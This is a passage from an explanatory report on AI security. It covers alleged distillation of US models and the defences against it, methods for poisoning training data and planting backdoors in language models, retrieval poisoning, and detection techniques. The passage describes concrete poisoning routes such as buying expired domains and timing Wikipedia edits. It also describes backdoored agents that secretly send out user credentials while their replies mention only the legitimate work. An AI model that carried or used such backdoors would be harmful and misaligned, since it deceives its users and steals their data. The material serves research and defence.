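Officials and companies often call distillation theft, but its legal status is less clear. It often breaks the terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would make the word apply to almost anything. LawAI considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current US law, and sees a stronger basis for a claim where distillers use false identities or other ways around access limits.

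DeepSeek had rebutted an earlier round of allegations in 2025, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. During *Nature*'s peer review of its paper on the reasoning model R1, the company denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web text used to train R1 contained some AI-written material. This reply does not cover the later campaigns. Z.AI, which Anthropic accused again in October, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

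### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic counted the exchanges on its own platform, and outsiders cannot check the count. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other firms saw the same actors in some cases. It also says the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests matched that company's published product plans. These claims are specific enough that the accused companies could try to refute them. OpenAI's separate complaint about DeepSeek adds some support. But both accusers compete with these companies, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long favoured.

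Evidence that a company collected answers also does not show how it used them. The MiniMax case comes closest to linking collection to use, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The advisory is weaker on this point, and its dates are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3, its general model, and R1. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but most of the twelve models came out later. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the Gemini 2.5 previews followed that spring, and Grok 4 came out in July. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the end of September, all after the period the advisory gives. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available early enough. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that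 OpenAI did not use.

The agencies may have combined several versions of each DeepSeek model. The company kept the names V3 and R1 for updated models during 2025, and answers from the newer US models could have gone into those updates. If so, most of the list has no bearing on the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI had published that model's weights for anyone to use, so its outputs were hardly a restricted capability.

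The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest criticism because the low figure had persuaded markets that a leading model could be built cheaply. The figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 technical report. That report had already limited it to the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so the criticism applies to those who quoted it as the model's full cost.

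### How much distillation contributed

No published measurement shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. Only the accused companies have the data to find out, which they could do by training the same model with and without the collected answers. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the companies' eagerness to collect the answers doesn't show how much the answers helped.

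DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges make up about 1% of the total in Anthropic's February report, although it may have collected far more from other providers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that models produced by distillation "appear to match" US ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

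In small experiments, Javaheri and colleagues trained open models on mathematics problems by distillation, by reinforcement learning, or by distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both. They explain that after distillation, a student was more likely to solve a problem at least once in many tries, so reinforcement learning had more successes to build on. The combined training covered only models with up to 3 billion weights, and the companies' actual procedures are unknown. Still, the result fits a middle position in which distillation gives a company a better starting point, but most of the computing and much of the improvement come afterwards.

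### Defences on the service

In its February report, Anthropic described classifiers that look for requests typical of distillation, tools that identify accounts acting together, and stricter identity checks for the kinds of account attackers used most. It also shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers, because each company sees only its own part of a campaign.

The agencies recommend similar monitoring, for example of individual subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also recommend changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that a provider could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style and route of its explanations, or move the account to a weaker model without notice. Secrecy makes it harder for an attacker to respond,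 but it also makes mistakes more harmful, because an honest customer can complain about a refused request but may not realize they have been given a weaker model, and so may rely on a worse answer or conclude that the product is poor.

By October, Anthropic had concentrated on protecting reasoning traces. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace, and that older models, which have weaker protections, can no longer read traces from recent ones. It also reports that a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to make the model reveal its full reasoning, and that Anthropic bans accounts it links to a campaign, sometimes within two hours of its start.

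Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that these measures cut the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract by 90 to 99%. It also reports that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

Even at that low rate, many of the blocked requests may be honest if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million requests, including 1,000 extraction attempts, and the classifier catches every attempt. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also blocks 999 of the 999,000 honest requests, so about half of the blocked requests are honest. If attacks made up a tenth of the traffic, fewer than 1% of the blocked requests would be honest. Anthropic has not published the share of attacks in its traffic, so customers cannot work out how likely a blocked request is to be a mistake.

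Some of those mistakes now cost money, because since September 24 Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests, even when the customer receives no answer, to make repeated attempts expensive. Several developers also had to change their software to comply with the new limits on conversations and traces, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic says that it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue, as The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports.

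The reduction is probably real, since a company that controls its own service can close a specific route to its data. The percentage is less certain. Anthropic cannot count extraction that it fails to recognise, so if attackers found a route it does not monitor, the measured total would fall without any fall in the true total. KultureGeek points out that the figures come from Anthropic's own measurements, and that a fall on one platform does not show that attackers have given up or stayed away from other providers. Anthropic does not know how long the defences will hold, and the defences cannot recover the answers that companies collected earlier, including the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba.

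### Making answers less useful for training

Researchers have also tried to produce answers that remain useful to readers but are poor training data for a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposed shifting the teacher's next-token probabilities towards tokens that would harm a student trained on them, while keeping the text likely under the original model. The provider does not know the attacker's model, so it estimates the harm on a small stand-in model. In the paper's tests, students learned much less from this text than from ordinary output when the teacher was equally accurate in both cases.

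However, Hartman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, observes that such methods often make traces hard to read, leaving broken syntax or long repetitions even when the final answer is right. These faults annoy customers and let an attacker identify which traces to discard. Hartman's alternative removes certain sentences that strongly influence the model's later steps but repeat information found elsewhere in the trace, so a reader loses little.

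Another approach rewrites the trace after the teacher has finished. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) builds on the fact that reasoning traces often contain self-talk. These remarks are of little use to a reader, but they are hard for students to predict, and by the formula for L, tokens with low probability contribute most to the training error. Human judges found that the rewritten traces kept their information, yet training on them weakened students with up to 32 billion weights. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) also aims to keep traces useful to people.

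Most of these tests assume that the attacker trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues instead treat the problem as a game. Let v be the value of an answer to the student, meaning how much training on it would help. The provider has to stay close to its original model, and its best defence is to make valuable answers rarer:

released probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)

The student can use only the answers that the provider releases, and its best response is to give the valuable ones more weight in training:

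training weight ∝ released probability × e^(ηv)

λ sets how strongly the defender suppresses valuable answers, and η sets how strongly the student upweights them. If two answers are equally likely, with values of 1 and 0, and λ = 1, the defended model gives the valuable answer only 27% of the time. If η is also 1, the student counts that answer e ≈ 2.7 times as heavily, which restores the original 50–50 balance. In practice, the student's estimate of v is imperfect, and the student cannot upweight an answer it never receives.

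On two sets of mathematics problems, students that weighted their data in this way were about 50% more accurate, in relative terms, than students that did not, even against the best existing defences. Allouah and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a real attacker could do more than reweight. They also designed a defence that needs less computation and combines the teacher with a small stand-in student. Its overhead on one problem set was about 1.6 times the teacher's running time, compared with 2.9 for the leading method, and it produced more readable traces. No defence was best on all three of protection, computational overhead and readability.

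Further training by the attacker is a bigger difficulty. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The students did worse after distillation, as intended. But after reinforcement learning, those trained at the two lower strengths almost caught up with a student trained on undefended traces, and did better than a model that had received reinforcement learning alone. The effect lasted at the highest strength, but only because the teacher had become very bad. Even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

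The same researchers tested the defence that the main providers use, showing customers a summary instead of the full reasoning trace. A weak model wrote approximate reasoning from the summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, this material helped a student model about as much as full traces did. The experiments used small students and mathematics problems, so the effect may differ for a leading model. If it holds there, a 99% fall in extracted reasoning tokens could correspond to a much smaller loss for the attacker, who still receives the ordinary answers. It is hard to make those answers less useful to a competitor without also making them less useful to paying customers, as with a proof that has steps missing.

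### Why tests before release miss much of this

Before release, a team can train a student model on its own model's answers and measure how much the student improves, or check whether particular prompts expose the original model's hidden reasoning. These tests depend on assumptions about how an attacker would later train the student, as the experiments with reinforcement learning showed. The team cannot observe a distillation campaign at this stage, because a campaign consists of many requests from many accounts and the model has no customers yet.

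The individual requests often look harmless. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which an ordinary business might well want. The request became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. The conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed on are even harder to judge individually, because real people had written them for ordinary reasons.

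A team can rehearse with simulated traffic, but it has to guess how attackers will behave and what share of real requests will come from them. The number of wrongly blocked customers depends on that share. Attackers also react to the release itself. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

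## Corrupting a model through its training data

An attacker who can tamper with a model's training data can change what the model does for everyone who uses it later. Extraction attacks, which copy a model by querying it, leave the original unchanged.

### Three aims and one formula

An attacker may want to lower a model's overall accuracy, change its answer on one chosen input (such as a single large payment), or plant a backdoor.

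In each case the attacker chooses records, not weights. The developer's training procedure chooses the weights, by making the error on the training data as small as it can. The attacker therefore looks for records that lead this procedure to a model that suits the attacker:

choose P to maximise G(θ_P)

where θ_P is the θ that minimises Σ_D ℓ(θ; x, y) + Σ_P ℓ(θ; x, y)

D is the set of clean records and P the set of poisoned ones. Each record has an input x and a label y. θ stands for the model's weights, and ℓ(θ; x, y) is the model's error, or loss, on one record. The two sums, one over D and one over P, together make up the training loss. θ_P stands for the weights that training produces when P is in the data, and G measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. An attacker who alters existing records takes them out of D and puts the altered versions into P.

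If the attacker wants to damage the model overall, G is the model's average error on ordinary inputs. If the attacker wants the answer a for one chosen input z, G is the probability that the model gives a for z. For a backdoor, G is the share of inputs with the trigger added for which the model gives a, minus a penalty for any loss of accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Researchers call this a two-level (or bilevel) problem because one optimisation sits inside another. Solving it exactly is infeasible for a large model, since the attacker must train a model to score each choice of P, and there are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 records from 100 candidates. In most experiments, researchers pick the poisoned records at random. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports that in three backdoor settings on the open language model Llama 3 8B, different random sets succeeded between 3% and 80% of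 the time, even with the same trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples. A low success rate may therefore only mean that the researchers drew a weak set.

### Flipped labels, triggers and correct labels

Suppose the fraud classifier uses only the amount of a payment and blocks everything above a threshold. Its training data contains genuine payments of 10, 20, 30 and 40 euros and frauds of 60, 70, 80 and 90 euros. Any threshold between 40 and 60 classifies all eight correctly, and the training procedure picks the midpoint, 50.

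An attacker now changes the labels of the 60-euro and 70-euro frauds to "genuine". The highest payment labelled "genuine" is then 70 euros and the lowest labelled fraud is 80 euros, so the threshold moves to 75 euros. The new classifier fits its training data perfectly, as the old one did, but it accepts half of the original frauds.

A backdoor needs a second feature. Let t be 1 when a payment has some odd combination of details that the attacker can produce, and 0 otherwise. The attacker leaves the original labels alone and adds payments of 70, 80 and 90 euros with t = 1, all labelled "genuine". A rule that blocks a payment when

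amount − 50t > 50

fits all eleven records. Ordinary payments have t = 0 and get the same verdict as before. A fraudster who can set t to 1 can spend up to 100 euros.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed that a neural network can be corrupted through its training data. They put a small pattern of bright pixels in the corner of some training images of handwritten digits and gave those images false labels. The network they trained still read ordinary digits well, but misread digits with the pattern. They did the same with photographs of road signs, and the network classified a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign.

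*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a variation on the digit experiment that helps explain why a network attaches the false label to the pattern and not to the digit. The researchers labelled 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 as "7" and put a white patch in the corner of each. The rest of the data consisted of correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The resulting network classified only 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as "7" when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without a patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Before the addition, the shapes of the digits were enough to predict the label "7". Afterwards, the same shapes also appeared with their true labels, so only the patch distinguished the images labelled "7". Clean data of the right kind can therefore strengthen a backdoor, rather than dilute the poison as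 one might expect.

Someone who checks the training records may notice false labels. Clean-label poisoning avoids this risk by using only correctly labelled examples. Suppose a fraudster wants to steal 55 euros, which the original classifier would block. He first buys something for 58 euros with his own card, and the purchase enters the training data correctly labelled "genuine". The classifier's cutoff, midway between the highest genuine payment and the lowest fraud, is now 59 euros, so the theft goes through. With images, the attacker slightly alters a correctly labelled picture so that its internal representation in the network is close to that of a target picture from another class. A network trained on the altered picture with its true label then tends to give the target the same label.

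With language models, even the poisoned records can look unrelated to the attack. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists, so the data contained no German. A second copy of the original model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. A person who read the poisoned lists would find nothing false in them. Such lists are known to pass a trait only between models that start from the same weights, which limits the attack to people who have the developer's starting model.

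### How outsiders get records into the data

Poisoning experiments usually start with a dataset that already contains poisoned data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could insert such data, and found two ways to do it.

One way to poison training data is to buy expired domains that appear in datasets made up of web addresses. LAION-400M pairs about 400 million image addresses with captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 images, and the same share of COYO-700M, a similar dataset. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release enough of its domains had expired that an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of the dataset for under $1,000. The researchers bought a few of the expired domains, served no images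 from them, and monitored the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also simulated the damage on their own copy of LAION-400M. The owner of a domain can replace an image but not its caption, so they chose addresses whose captions already suited the attack. With 1,000 poisoned images, 0.00025% of the total, the model trained on this copy mislabeled a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a second test, they tried to get a particular image flagged as obscene and succeeded in over 90% of trials.

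The other way is to alter a page just before it is copied. Wikipedia does not allow developers to crawl its live pages and offers them periodic snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the article is copied stays in that snapshot permanently. The snapshot procedure visits articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They used records of how long past reversions took to estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits, and they accept that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

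Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains in this way and found none. Six datasets now come with a fingerprint of each image's contents so that users can detect changes. This check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. In one older dataset, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the originals.

Most web text does not come from Wikipedia or from a published list of addresses. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. They traced simulated comments through the steps that turn a web crawl into training data:

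P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of a typical dataset, but an attacker would reach that share only by posting on every suitable page in the crawl. The researchers also posted nothing on live sites, whose protections against automated comments could lower the estimate. No text in online advertisements reached the dataset, because the crawler never captured it.

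After this first stage of training, called *pretraining*, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that organisations often collect these examples from crowd workers or open communities and struggle to vet them. Attackers can also corrupt a model through user feedback. Developers use people's ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer, and then train the language model to score well on it. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, describes how a backdoor in the reward model can pass into the language model during this training.

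A company can also download a model that someone else has already poisoned. An outsider who poisons training data has to keep the poison inconspicuous, and studies of such attacks usually assume that it makes up at most 5% of the data. According to *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a malicious model builder has no such limit and could poison all of it. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as the malicious builder, fine-tuning two open models of 4 and 8 billion weights to carry out software tasks on a user's computer. When the system date was in 2026, the models also sent the user's credentials to an outside address in at least 99.6% of cases. Their replies mentioned only the legitimate work, because the training examples had paired the theft with replies that did not mention it.

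### A share of the data or a number of documents

How much poison an attack needs depends on its aim. If the aim is overall damage, the poisoned share ε of the data matters. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, write the training loss as

L = (1 − ε) · L_clean + ε · L_poison

In a smooth model, poisoning a small share ε of the training data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, so a small change in the weights raises the loss in proportion to the square of that change. Doubling the poisoned share should therefore quadruple the damage. In the paper's pretraining runs, the damage rose as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training. The paper's explanation is that rare examples carry much of the useful information.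 With the predicted or the measured exponents, an attacker has to add more poison as the dataset grows to do the same harm.

Researchers long assumed that planting a backdoor required poisoning a fixed share of the training data. Earlier pretraining experiments let the attacker control a set percentage, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in what was then the largest pretraining experiment on poisoning.

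The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, which is close to the best use of a given computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

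The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, the trigger, and then a run of random tokens. To measure success, Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token in the text. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Random tokens are improbable, so gibberish has a high perplexity. A perplexity 50 higher than that of the text without the trigger already meant visibly worse writing.

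The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the 13-billion-parameter model. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared at about the same point in training in all four sizes, after the models had processed a similar number of poisoned documents.

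The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents of that length the attacker would have needed if the older assumption of 0.1% had been right.

| Model size (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
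| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, the difference is between 250 documents, which one person could write, and 155,000. Anthropic, some of whose researchers took part, points out that this helps attackers less than it seems to, because their main difficulty is getting any of their documents into the dataset. Someone who controls one page that is sure to be included can make that page longer.

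Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, a switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour.

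The pattern also held in fine-tuning, with a more harmful aim. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse dangerous requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. With 20 poisoned examples, the curve gives a success rate of 61% in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in one of 100,000. With 50, it gives about 86% and 85%. Other formulas would fit about as well, as the researchers say, so the curve should not be stretched to much larger datasets. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's own service, behaved similarly but needed more poisoned examples. The speed of learning mattered more than the amount of clean data. In one series of runs on that model, lowering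 the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of examples needed from 20 to 90.

### What later training does to a backdoor

Developers usually train a model further between pretraining and release, so a backdoor also has to survive that training. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, it often did not. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poison. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed removed the backdoor almost completely. They also taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training of this kind brought it close to zero in Pythia. However, these examples directly countered the planted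 behaviour. A developer who does not know about a backdoor cannot target it in this way, and the usual safety training may not cover it.

The researchers limited their claims to the simple behaviours they had tested. According to Anthropic's account, nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for models larger than 13 billion weights, already a modest size in 2025, or for harmful behaviours such as writing insecure code.

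In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that would make an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, run a command that gives an attacker control of the machine. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used clean data to train each model to act as an agent.

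In the largest model, the backdoor survived all the later stages of training. When the trigger was a type of folder name that might occur in a user's own request, the agent produced the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. With a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. With 32 attempts, the middle model's rate was 51.9% and the smallest model's was 13.1%. A trigger made of rare symbols was much less effective, at 10.5% in the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and the poisoned models matched clean ones on tests of ability.

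However, 0.1% of this dataset is about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. With 250 documents, which had been enough for gibberish, the rate was 0.0% at every model size. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to a harmful action that has to survive later training.

It is less clear whether such an attack also needs a fixed, though higher, number of poisoned documents. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the middle model ran the command on 20.8% of prompts after training on 40 billion tokens, while the largest model ran it on 0.8% after training on 100 billion. This looks like dilution by the larger training set, and it runs against the finding that larger models are more vulnerable. But each figure comes from a single training run, and chance could explain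 much of the gap. At the 0.1% rate, where the researchers trained each model three times, the largest model's results with this trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with later training removing more of the poisoning's effect in larger models. They poisoned models of up to 1.3 billion weights with text that favoured one brand over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised the models' preference for the brand by about 19 percentage points after pretraining, at nearly every size. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of the increase and the largest kept 2.6. The two results may be compatible. A general preference shows up in ordinary conversations, so fine-tuning on them can change it. A backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in clean data, so training on that data has little occasion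 to alter the backdoor. Neither study tested models above 4 billion weights, so neither shows what would happen in a leading commercial model.

### How far the fixed number extends

For fine-tuning, there is better evidence that the number of examples matters, even for harmful actions. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 versions of their credential-stealing agent with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it usually did with about 1,000 or more. Clean examples kept the behaviour tied to its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never showed the behaviour without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore benefits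 from clean data, as in the experiment with the white patch.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on what the model has to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of several strings that must all be present. With nine strings, some training runs failed to learn the trigger from 10,000 examples, and with ten strings, most failed. The figures of 250 documents, 750 examples and 50 examples therefore apply to particular behaviours and training methods, and developers cannot assume that smaller amounts of poison are harmless.

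*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) proposes a reason why adding clean data protects so little. It analyses how strong a trigger must be to backdoor a single artificial neuron. If the neuron cannot adapt its features to the data, the required strength α grows as π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share of the data. If it can, part of it becomes a detector for the trigger, and α grows only as π^(−1/4). When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 100 times as strong in the first case but only 10 times as strong in the second. This does not show that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for any amount of data, since the trigger must still become stronger as the data grows, and a single neuron is much simpler than a language model. But it suggests why estimates based on simpler models would understate the danger.

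### Poisoning what a model looks up

Many products use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches a collection for documents related to the user's question and places them in a language model's input. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence the answers without touching the training data. Very few malicious documents are needed, because the search selects only the few documents closest to the question. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative AI, an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded over 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question.

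Agents that store notes from earlier tasks and consult them later have the same weakness, and Hu and colleagues cite attacks on such long-term memory. Both kinds of attack leave the model's weights unchanged, so they are not data poisoning in the sense used so far, and deleting the documents or notes ends them. But the collection keeps changing after release, so a test before release covers only the documents it contained at the time.

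## Looking for poisoned data and hidden backdoors

The usual test of accuracy on held-out inputs rarely reveals a backdoor, because those inputs seldom contain the trigger. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can score the same as a clean one. If the trigger occurs in one ordinary input in a million, a random test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing it, and the resulting error would lower the measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

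In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues measured how backdoors triggered by a small white square affected the accuracy of four image classifiers. Their backdoored road-sign classifier was 96.5% accurate, compared with 96.8% for a clean version, yet it gave the attacker's chosen label to 97.4% of images with the square. Accuracy fell by at most 2.6 percentage points across the four classifiers, and a team would notice even that drop only if it had a clean version for comparison.

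Language models behave similarly. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that scores on three of four standard benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of clean fine-tuned models. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, the changes ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to talk into harmful answers by ordinary means. Crude backdoors can therefore leave traces, but a team cannot conclude from a change of a few benchmark points that someone has planted one.

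### Checks before training

The earliest checks concern the data. A provenance record lists who supplied each batch of data, when, and how they collected and labelled it. A team can use these records to leave out sources that strangers can edit. If it later finds a poisoned example, it can examine everything else from the same supplier.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A team that stores a dataset's hash when it approves the data can detect later tampering, such as someone replacing images on an expired domain. The check will not detect poison that was already in the data when the team approved it.

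Removing duplicates stops an attacker from gaining influence by submitting the same record a thousand times. It would probably have missed the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to backdoor their language models, because each contained a different sequence of random tokens. Outlier removal, which discards records that look unlike the rest, might have caught those documents. But it would be unlikely to catch the fraudster's correctly labelled 58-euro purchase, which looks like any other.

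Outlier removal also needs a standard of what is normal. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work in which outlier removal became much less effective without a trusted clean dataset. In that work, the attacker could mount a stronger attack when at least 30% of the data was poisoned.

### Looking for a separate cluster of activations

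Once a network has trained on the data, a team can examine how it processes each record. If a network classifies a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit, it does so because of the note and the stop sign's features, whereas it recognises a real speed-limit sign by other features. Chen and colleagues looked for this difference in the *activations*, the numbers that the network's neurons output while processing an input.

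A tester can look for poisoned data by training a network on the suspect data, running every training record through it and keeping the activations of the last hidden layer. The tester then groups the records by label, compresses each record's activations to ten numbers, and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to split each group into two clusters. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, this separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. The same procedure on the raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, which is worse than the 90% from calling every image clean.

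K-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the team still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues compared ways of making that decision, using poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. One was the silhouette score, which measures how distinct two clusters are. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for the poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for the clean ones. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.10 would have caught a ninth but also flagged three clean classes.

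Retraining the network without the suspect cluster worked better. The new network classifies the removed records, and the team calculates

r = l / p

where l is the number of records that get their original label back and p is the number that get the most common other label. Genuine records mostly get their own label back, while a stop sign with a sticky note now becomes a stop sign. The highest r for a poisoned class was 0.13 and the lowest for a clean class was 3.5, so a threshold of 1 classified all twenty cases correctly. The team can then correct the false labels and continue training. On the digits this removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the corrected records, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for training from scratch.

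These near-perfect results come from easy cases, in which poison made up 9% to 33% of a class. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, poison made up 0.00016% of the text, and splitting that text into two clusters would almost certainly separate ordinary topics or styles rather than poison from clean text. Pretraining text also has no class labels to group by. Even with images, the clusters overlap when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested the method on trigger-like weaknesses that arise without an attacker, and sets of only clean images often scored as high as sets that included triggered ones.

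### Searching for a small trigger

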